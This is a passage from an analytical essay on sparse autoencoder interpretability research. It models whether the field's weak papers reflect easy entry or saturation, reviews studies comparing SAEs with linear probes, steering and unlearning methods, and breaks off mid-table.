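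But the second scientist steps in only "if nobody else does". The model doesn't cover the case where thirty newcomers read the same list of open problems and choose the same one. In that case, openness would still make the project more likely to get done, but much of the extra effort would be wasted.

### How much work is left after the download

DuPont's mice became free to license, but researchers still needed a laboratory, animal care and months of experiments. Landsat images were still expensive after 1995. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that an average study needed at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if colleagues shared them. In both cases, researchers still had good reason to think carefully about whether a project was worth doing.

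An NHANES paper needs only a computer and free data, and an afternoon with a finished SAE costs about $10 in computing. SAE research is therefore much closer in cost to NHANES research than to work with the mice or the satellite images, so the encouraging results from those two cases are less relevant to it.

Landsat's later history suggests that free data needn't lead to formulaic work. The images became free online in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports a rapid expansion in scientific and practical uses. The paper has no comparison group, but it recommends Landsat as an example to other space agencies, which would be strange if free images had mainly produced junk. Turning satellite images into a finding about forests or disease still takes expertise. Comparing an SAE fairly with a linear probe takes similar care, but researchers can publish a labelled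 latent without making that comparison.

### Checking the result

Suchak and colleagues recommend better statistical practice, and accept that correction for multiple tests may be unnecessary when a researcher tests a known link in a second dataset. SAE researchers can repeat a test on new data much more easily, because they can run the model on new text at any time, while a survey user may wait two years for new participants. Anyone with a model's weights can also suppress a latent and see what happens, which is impossible with the vitamin D levels of people surveyed in 2009. Linear probes and models with random weights provide further comparisons. There is therefore less excuse for weak evidence in SAE research than in the survey papers.

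Shared SAEs are less reliable than knock-out mice or Landsat images, though. Geneticists can confirm which gene a mouse lacks, and someone who sees a cleared forest in a satellite image can visit the site to check. Everyone who downloads a shared dictionary gets the same weights, but what each latent represents is uncertain, and often fewer than half the latents recur when researchers retrain the SAE. Agreement among ten laboratories using a well-understood mouse is strong evidence, but ten papers that agree about a latent in one dictionary may all be describing an accident of a single training run.

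Resource centres deal with part of this problem for biologists by certifying their samples. Benchmarks such as SAEBench, and the extra training runs in Gemma Scope 2, give SAE researchers some of the same assurance. But researchers can't check a dictionary against a known standard, as a centre can with a cell line, because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model.

### What researchers get credit for

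As the number of NHANES papers grew, their authorship also changed. From 2014 to 2020, two of the 25 papers had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. The survey was equally available everywhere, so different career incentives are a plausible explanation for the shift. Suchak and colleagues suggest this, but add that a few small groups could also have produced a very large number of papers with automated tools.

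Cancer researchers were also under pressure to produce quick results. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would refuse a project unless they expected progress within five years. Scholars on short mentorship programmes have far less time than that, but most want to become good researchers, and they usually have a mentor who will notice bad work. A paper mill's clients only need a publication, so the worst NHANES papers are a poor guide to what newcomers to SAEs will produce.

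Attention is another reward, and newcomers may find it harder to get as a field grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject had more papers, its most-cited papers were more likely to stay at the top, which Chu and Evans measured partly by comparing the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. In those years, new papers also struggled to get noticed unless they cited the most-cited ones.

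Chu and Evans did not have a natural experiment like the mouse agreements. Subjects usually grow as they get older, and Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary text that age could explain both the growth and the stable rankings. Researchers in a young subject might try many ideas and settle on a few good ones, and the subject might then expand because those ideas work. SAE research is also much smaller, with hundreds of papers, while the subjects in their data average more than 370,000.

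Their result is more relevant to machine learning as a whole, where SAE papers compete for readers. A newcomer with an unfamiliar method may find it safer to present it as an improvement to SAEs, because reviewers already know SAEs. A really new idea could also go uncited for years in such a large field, and anyone judging the field by its most-cited papers would think that new ideas had stopped coming.

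## How can easy entry be mistaken for saturation?

An influx of beginners could have made the average SAE paper less useful between 2023 and 2026, and many people would mistake that decline for a shortage of useful results left to find. The influx would also lower the value of the next paper, because a beginner would probably write it. Saturation limits what even an experienced researcher can achieve, so only a fall in the value of the next paper by a researcher of fixed ability can be evidence of it, though crowding can cause that fall too.

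### Eighty newcomers

Suppose a field has twenty researchers who each finish one project a year, and each project is worth 5 units to the field, for a total of 100. Free tools then bring in eighty beginners, who each finish one project a year worth 1 unit. The total rises to 180, but the average falls from 5 to 1.8. This is a composition effect, because the average falls when beginners join even though the original twenty are as productive as before.

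A second field also grows from twenty researchers to a hundred. The newcomers are as able as the original twenty, but good results are running out, so every project is now worth 1.8.

| | Before | After, with easy entry | After, with saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Total value | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Average project | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A newcomer's project | – | 1 | 1.8 |
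| A project by one of the first twenty | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |

The total and the average are the same in both fields, and a newcomer's project is worth less in the healthy field. An observer can tell the two fields apart only by following the first twenty researchers. Readers of papers in the healthy field would still have reason to complain, because ten papers picked at random used to include ten good ones and now include about two.

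Something similar may have happened to research in general. The number of researchers in the US grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, but the economy's productivity grew no faster, so each researcher seemed to contribute about a sixth as much. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that a large part of this decline is a composition effect. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% as their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If average ability halved, output per unit of ability fell to about a third of its old level rather than a sixth, so the composition effect explains much of the decline but not all.

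Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. For example, people who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession were less able than average. But pay is only a rough guide to ability, and beginners in SAE research are mostly inexperienced rather than less able. Many of them will improve, so this composition effect should shrink once fewer newcomers arrive.

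Citations can show a similar pattern. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation*, a 2021 economics paper on scientific collaboration, found that the share of papers nobody cited had grown, while the number of papers with at least one citation had kept pace with total citations. It suggests congestion and overproduction as the reason. But a healthy field that also gained many minor papers would produce the same figures.

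### Crowding and saturation in one equation

Even if all researchers were equally able, output per person could fall for two different reasons. In an appendix to a newer version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) use an equation that separates them. With some of the letters changed, it is:

new results per year = χ × K^φ × (qn)^λ

Here n is the number of researchers, q is their average ability, K is the stock of existing results and χ is a constant. A composition effect is a fall in q.

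The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is ½, it takes four times as many researchers to produce twice as much, because they get in each other's way.

The exponent φ describes how old results affect the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Economists call the negative case "fishing out", and saturation is an advanced form of it.

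Crowding and fishing out have the same effect on long-run growth in this kind of model, because the population of researchers keeps growing. But they are very different for someone choosing a research topic. If half the people in a crowded field leave, those who remain get more done. Leaving doesn't help in a saturated field, because it doesn't make the results people have already found available to discover again.

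Suppose a field has 100 equally useful questions, and 100 equally able researchers each pick one at random without talking to each other. On average they will cover about 63 questions and leave 37 untouched. The next person to pick at random has a 37% chance of finding an open question, so the expected value of a randomly chosen project has fallen by almost two thirds. But someone who first checks which questions are open can still do a project as valuable as the first one. This field is crowded, but it would be saturated only if the researchers had covered all 100 questions, so that checking first no longer helped.

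### Why people keep joining

Economists have studied this problem in fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was a sign that fisheries yielded no economic rent, meaning profit beyond the cost of fishing. When anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until that profit is gone. People can therefore mistake a crowd of poor fishermen for a sign that the sea is running out of fish.

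A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a simple case. If n boats together catch an − bn² fish and each boat costs p to rent, another boat will join as long as the average catch is worth more than p. Its owner ignores the fish that the other boats will no longer catch. The fishery ends up with (a − p)/b boats, twice the number that would make the most profit. The chapter also quotes a 1994 estimate that Norway could cut its fleet by two thirds and still catch as many fish.

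The same reasoning applies to research projects. Let the total value of n similar projects be A√n, where A measures how much there is to discover. This is the equation above with λ = ½ and the other terms combined into A. Each project costs c, in the same units as value, and researchers share the credit equally.

1. Each researcher gets A√n divided by n, which is A/√n.
2. People join as long as A/√n is more than c, so entry stops when A/√n = c. That gives n = (A/c)².
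3. One more project adds only about A/(2√n) to the total, half of what its author gets. The rest is credit that would have gone to other people.
4. The field as a whole gains from new projects only until A/(2√n) = c, which gives n = (A/2c)².

Free entry therefore brings in four times the efficient number of projects. In the fishery it brought in twice the efficient number, so the multiple depends on the shape of the curve.

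With A = 100 and c = 10, entry stops at 100 projects. If free tools halve the cost c to 5, entry stops at 400.

| | A | c | Projects | Average value | Value of the next project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Cheaper entry | 100 | 5 | 400 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Saturation, before anyone leaves | 50 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Saturation, after people leave | 50 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

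In this model, cheaper entry halves the value of the next project, from 5 to 2.5, although there is as much to discover as before. All projects are of equal quality, so a change in the mix of projects can't explain the fall. The next project is still worth half its cost, as it was at the start.

Saturation halves A instead. At first the average project and the next one are worth as much as they are after cheaper entry. But projects still cost 10, so people lose by doing them and gradually leave, until only 25 projects remain and the average is back to 10. In the long run, then, the value of a paper depends on the cost of writing one, while the amount left to discover determines how many people write them. Comparing what an able researcher can achieve in different years is therefore a fair test of saturation only if the number of competitors hasn't changed much.

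*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) reaches a similar result for digital products that compete for limited attention. When anyone can enter, the return to each builder depends on the cost of entry, not the size of the market. The title calls this saturation, but it is closer to what SAE researchers would call crowding. The ambiguity goes back to at least 1833, when the economist William Forster Lloyd wrote, in a passage quoted in the FAO chapter, that a common pasture has a "point of saturation", beyond which no prudent farmer would add more cattle. Lloyd pointed out that if farmers opened several full pastures as one common, this point would shift at once and they would add more cattle, although the amount of grass would be the same.

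### How much does the crowding waste?

At the start of the example, 100 projects produce 1,000 units of value and cost 1,000, so the field gains nothing overall. The efficient number of projects is 25, which would have produced 500 units at a cost of 250, a gain of 250. After tools halve the cost of a project, free entry produces 2,000 units at a cost of 2,000, so crowding again eliminates the gain. The efficient number is now 100 projects, which would have produced a gain of 500, twice what was possible before.

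This result is harsher than some economic theory suggests. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied firms that take customers from each other. In one example, the ideal number of firms is three, five or eight, but seven, thirteen or twenty-six enter, respectively. As the cost of setting up a firm approaches zero, the number of surplus firms can grow without limit, yet the loss to society disappears if competition pushes prices down to costs. The loss remains in another example, where the firms act as a cartel and newcomers only divide up a fixed profit. SAE research has no prices to correct the problem, so the cartel is probably the closer comparison, though a newly labelled latent usually adds something, even if only a little.

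Coordination can reduce the waste, but only if a few organisations make most of the decisions. In the FAO's fishery, two fishermen with exclusive access would run a third more boats than is efficient, compared with twice as many under open access. In the research model with A = 100 and c = 10, free entry leads to 100 projects, while one organisation in charge of everything would stop at 25. Two rival organisations would run about 56 in total, and ten would run about 90. The field will therefore still be crowded if many mentors each coordinate only their own students.

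### Assumptions that may not hold

The model assumes that researchers share credit equally, but a well-known group may get most of the credit for a result that several groups found together. Fewer beginners will join if they expect this, though more will if they overestimate their chances. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) also considers researchers who publish partial solutions to gain a reputation. Publishing them can delay the full solution if it discourages an important researcher from working on the problem. A field where everyone posts early results might therefore have many entrants and still put off the person most likely to make progress.

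Repeating a study may also be worth more than in the example with 100 questions, where a second answer to the same question is worth nothing. Many latents don't recur after retraining, so a second team that finds the same latent in an independently trained dictionary adds useful evidence.

The model also leaves out the benefit of training. Suppose a project costs 10 but teaches its author skills that will later be worth 5 to the field, so its net cost is 5. The efficient number of projects is then 100 instead of 25. Beginners who ignore the later benefit will still start 100 projects, so the field will be the right size, even though it looked four times too crowded when training was left out.

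Suppose instead that the extra 5 units are a better chance of a job, gained at the expense of other applicants. Beginners will act as though a project costs them only 5, and up to 400 will join, but the efficient number is still 25. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a related problem among research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. When AI helps many of them produce impressive work, an impressive application improves each applicant's chances less. The advantage of having an SAE paper would likewise shrink as more applicants had one, so entry would stop below 400. Most first papers probably offer both training and a credential, and the case for welcoming more of them depends on which benefit is larger.

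Newcomers can also take up experienced researchers' time. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* points out that a researcher who joins another project harms collaborators on existing ones by giving them less time. In the example with eighty newcomers, suppose the original twenty researchers supervise them and have less time for their own work. If the value of each original researcher's own work falls from 5 to 4, the field's total is 160, still well above the original 100. If it falls to 1, the total is back to 100 and the newcomers have added nothing overall.

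Finally, the model assumes an unlimited supply of new people. Free tools may instead have drawn researchers away from other topics. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies a fixed number of researchers who choose between problems, and finds that too many choose the most rewarding ones.

In their simplest example, two researchers choose between a popular problem worth 10 if solved and a neglected one worth 6. One person has a 50% chance of solving either, and two people working separately on the same problem have a 75% chance. If both choose the popular problem, each can expect half of 7.5, or 3.75. Switching to the neglected one would bring only 3, so neither switches, even though the expected total would rise from 7.5 to 8 if one of them did.

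Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that competing researchers solve the best problems too soon, which leaves fewer good ones open at any time. A crowded field can therefore become saturated earlier than it otherwise would, so its weak papers may result first from easy entry and later from saturation.

The bias can also go the other way for unusual questions. Mankiw and Whinston show that when customers value variety, too few firms may enter, because a firm with a new product doesn't capture all the benefit it creates. Similarly, a linguist who brings a new question to SAEs may help the field more than they are credited for in citations. The field could therefore have too many people labelling latents in Gemma 2 2B while still having too few asking new questions.

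### Four ways to tell the difference

Nobody can observe A, but some of its effects are visible.

| What to measure | If beginners lower the average | If researchers duplicate each other | If useful results are running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a fixed cohort | Steady | Falls on popular questions, holds up on others | Falls on all SAE questions |
| Best results each year | As good as before | As good, but several teams reach them together | Weaker |
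| Overlap between papers | High or low | High | Even unusual projects find little |
| Repair of known faults | Continues | Several teams repair the same fault | Slows down despite serious attempts |

The most direct test would be to follow a fixed cohort, such as everyone who published on SAEs before Gemma Scope came out in July 2024, and have their work from each year judged by people who don't know its date. The cohort would have to include researchers who later left the field. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's research declines throughout their career, but that the decline is easy to miss because abler scientists go on publishing for longer. Tracking only the researchers who stayed could therefore hide a real fall in quality. Without an adjustment for age, an ordinary career decline could also look like saturation,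 though SAE research is only a few years old, so ageing should matter much less than people leaving.

Ekerdt and Wu's appendix makes such a comparison for inventors, counting citations to patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career and adjusting for the year of each patent. Inventors who started in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, as one would expect if newcomers had become weaker on average. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that nobody can fully separate the effects of when people started, how experienced they are and what year it is. The 2010s inventors may have been less able, or they may have needed longer to learn a more complicated subject.

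Many early SAE researchers became mentors, which also makes saturation harder to identify. Supervising beginners may have hurt their own projects, and this would look like saturation. Their names also appear on their students' papers, so the average value of papers bearing their names could fall even while they did more good than ever. Counting only papers on which they did most of the work would remove the second problem but not the first.

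Comparing the best results of each year avoids the composition effect almost entirely, because adding weak papers doesn't make the strongest ones worse. But more projects also mean more chances of a lucky success. If each project has a 1% chance of producing something important, twenty projects have an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 63% chance. Five times as many projects should therefore produce somewhat better top results, even if newcomers only occasionally do excellent work. If the best work is only as good as it was before the field grew, that is weak evidence of saturation. This comparison also takes time, because the importance of a result may not be clear for years.

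Measuring overlap requires reading the papers, not just comparing their keywords, and recording each one's model, layer, dictionary and question. The most informative papers are those with little overlap. If competent researchers apply SAEs to new questions and regularly find nothing useful, crowding can't be the reason. If those papers do find useful results while further studies of refusal in the same model add nothing, the field has a problem with how people choose topics.

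Repairs to SAEs are easier to date than discoveries because researchers have named several specific faults, including shrinkage, dead latents and absorption. For each fault, we can record when it was first described, how many teams tried to fix it and whether the fix worked on real language models. The record has to include failed attempts, which researchers often don't publish, because a lack of progress is weak evidence of saturation if hardly anyone has tried. A fault in the shared dictionaries could also hold back every team at once and make the field look saturated when it only needs better tools. If repairing that fault leads to new results on old questions, the field hadn't run out of results.

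## What did the many small papers find?

The best-known small papers on SAEs found more faults than uses. Researchers learned to train dictionaries with fewer gaps and smaller reconstruction errors, but simpler methods usually did better than SAEs on practical tasks. Some papers describe a fault in the latents, some refine the training method, some compare SAEs with a baseline, and many apply SAEs to another model or task.

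### Latents that miss obvious cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, checked whether Gemma Scope's dictionaries have a latent for each first letter. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated a narrower latent for that one word. The narrow latent's direction had only about a fifth as much "starts with S" in it as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the narrow latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Deleting only the part of it unrelated to "starts with S" had no significant effect.

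The sparsity penalty causes this fault, which the team named absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs both latents active at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a value of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the SAE toward the one with the smaller penalty, in which the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short".

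Absorption also occurred in a toy experiment with four invented concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader one into the narrower. Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser SAEs. No SAE identified first letters as well as a linear probe. A dashboard won't reveal the problem, because every text it shows for the "starts with S" latent contains a word starting with S.

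Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for any texts that should activate a latent but don't. They gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, they tested 1,347 with high automatic interpretability scores. They found 82 (6%) that activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations can't explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

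The six percent figure comes from a test that excluded nearly four fifths of the latents in the original sample, either because they were active too rarely or because they didn't respond reliably even to shortened versions of their own examples. The problem could well be more common among the excluded latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger, so training a bigger SAE makes this problem worse, as it does absorption.

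### Is there one correct dictionary?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the complete list of a model's basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

In one test, researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated something already there. They could usually predict the outcome from how closely the latent's direction matched any direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

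They then trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents and found that those directions often broke down further. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the breakdown was far from exact. Even so, it is hard to regard the Einstein latent as a basic unit of the model's representations.

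Two teams that label individual latents in dictionaries of different sizes can therefore describe different sets of concepts in the same model, and neither set has to be wrong. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

### Better ways to train an SAE

Several early refinements replaced the L1 penalty, which shrinks every active latent. One, TopK, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This method is simple, but it allows as many latents for a token with little information as for a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead.

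Suppose a batch has two tokens and k is 2. The first token's latents have values of 5, 4 and 3, and the second token's have 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch (5, 4, 3 and 1), so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

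BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. In one test it used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Compared with JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own threshold, BatchTopK had smaller reconstruction errors on Gemma 2 2B at every level of sparsity, but it damaged the model's predictions less only at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents per token. The team didn't test whether people could interpret the latents more easily.

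BatchTopK also lets a researcher set the average number of active latents directly, instead of training several SAEs to find the right penalty. This convenience probably helped it spread. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a further refinement, uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

A second refinement targeted absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own. So must the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes, and the loss adds up all five errors. If a "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048, it must still activate on the word "short", because a later latent that covers that word is missing from the first reconstruction.

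| Measure on Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On almost every measure they held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. The nesting partly fixed a fault that another small team had described only a few months earlier, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run.

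Refinements also lead to more refinements. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extended the published Matryoshka code to test an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. But better scores on SAE measures don't show that a design is more useful for anything else.

### SAEs against simpler methods

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They measured success with multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left about one in seven.

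Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so the team forced it to a negative value whenever it was active. In one case, setting a latent for evolution and natural selection to around −20 made the model switch confidently to a wrong answer on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with almost no damage elsewhere. Removing many topics meant changing 10 or 20 latents at once, and the side effects grew. The team compared this with an existing method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography, but less to predictions on ordinary web text.

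SAEs did worse at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

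Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept. Difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, which cost under a cent in total at less than $0.00006 each. SAEs have the advantage of needing no labelled data, but this matters little when people can already name the concept and a language model can write the examples.

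Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark understated how well SAEs can steer. When they used a supervised method to select and label the latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from steering with the wrong latents. But supervision needs labelled data, which makes using an SAE less attractive.

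### A hundred datasets and one safety task

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each, they trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations and SAE probes on a small set of latents.

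To avoid favoring methods that scored well by chance, the team chose a method for each task using validation data, then measured its score on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

SAE probes gave no overall advantage in the four settings where the team had expected them to do better: when data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. The team had expected an advantage because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns. But an SAE probe could fail because its latent had learned an English phrase instead of the idea. One latent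 for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French.

The team compared eight SAE designs, from the October 2023 original to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's highest value across the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly looked at the last token. When they also tried the highest value, on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text, so more than half of those wins had depended on a weak baseline.

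In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on detecting users who intend harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used about 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

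A linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as before. Probes based on a single latent scored lower. Probes with five or more latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but less well on the new ones, contrary to the team's prediction. The researchers suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This improved the results, but the SAE probes still didn't match the linear probe.

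Part of the gap came from information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on new prompts, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. A drop of nearly 0.05 is large for a safety filter that could otherwise be almost perfect.

Sam Marks, another SAE researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task. The test assumes that a classifier based on a few understandable concepts will work better on unfamiliar data, and that may be false. Smith and colleagues had already admitted they were "a lot more confused" about this point than when they started. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but much better evidence about how to detect harmful prompts. It contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower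 priority.

### One more model, one more task

Most application papers address a narrower question than these comparisons, and some have opposite aims. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes information about language from text representations so that a search in one language can find relevant documents in another. The methods tested on CLaS-Bench, the benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, strengthen the same kind of information. The best SAE method scored 42.3, while a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

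Other papers use latents to study language. One looks for latents that represent tense and tests whether the English ones can steer the model. Another compares how a model represents grammar in Chinese and English. Linguists may learn something from such work even if an SAE never beats a linear probe. The conclusions depend on whether a latent tracks the grammar or only certain words. Researchers can check this by changing the vocabulary while keeping the grammar the same.

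*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a model for designing drugs. It expands activations of 256 numbers into 1,024 latents and repeats the training with five random starts. No released dictionary would have fitted this model, but an SAE this small takes little compute to train. A paper like this extends the method to a new kind of model but does little to settle whether SAEs are better than the alternatives elsewhere.

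Three papers on unlearning are all incremental in the sense used here, but the first led to the other two. Farrell and colleagues reported a disappointing result and suggested ways to improve their method, including wider dictionaries. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported success with a modified version five months later, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026) examined dictionary width.

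A few applications did beat a baseline. In one experiment where labelled data was scarce, removing SAE latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of success niche, because an SAE is likely to capture a simple concept like "is a regular expression". One classification study also found that SAE features beat ordinary activations on safety-related datasets, but its baseline used only the last token, and this kind of choice had made SAEs look better in the past.

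### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more successful at showing researchers problems in their data. Early in the harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was a latent for question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by using punctuation. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the SAE contributed to its near-perfect score.

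Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. They read the mismatched sentences and found that the latent was often right. They then had three language models label 1,000 CoLA sentences by majority vote, and the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. On that 25%, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, probably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels.

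In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best latents mainly detected full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

The team later showed that ordinary probes could uncover both faults, though they had found both with the SAE first. For the second fault, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. A probe gives only one direction for each task, while a dictionary can point to several unrelated differences at once, many of them already labeled on Neuronpedia. Ease of use is a modest advantage, but it helps someone who would otherwise never have checked the data. The SAE also doesn't have to belong to the model under study, so a dictionary for Gemma 2 can reveal faults in data that a team plans to use on a much larger model.

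SAEs can find things that nobody has thought to label, which makes them useful for suggesting hypotheses. Linear probes can't do this, so they are not a complete substitute here, though other methods may be. Marks and his colleagues used SAEs in an exercise where teams audited a model, but searching text by meaning worked well too. Marks had also used an SAE to stop a classifier from relying on gender to guess people's professions, without any data that separated the two. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text was also effective.

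Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists. A commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because people could put the effort into collecting better data instead. An application where an SAE finds something important that the obvious alternatives miss would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

### Did cheap entry expose the weaknesses?

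People outside the large laboratories, many of them new to research, produced much of the evidence against SAEs, mostly with dictionaries that others had released.

| Result | Paper posted | Shared tools used | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | September 2024 | Gemma Scope, SAELens, Neuronpedia | A team at LASR Labs |
| Limits of SAE unlearning | October 2024 | Gemma Scope, plus its own SAEs | MATS participants |
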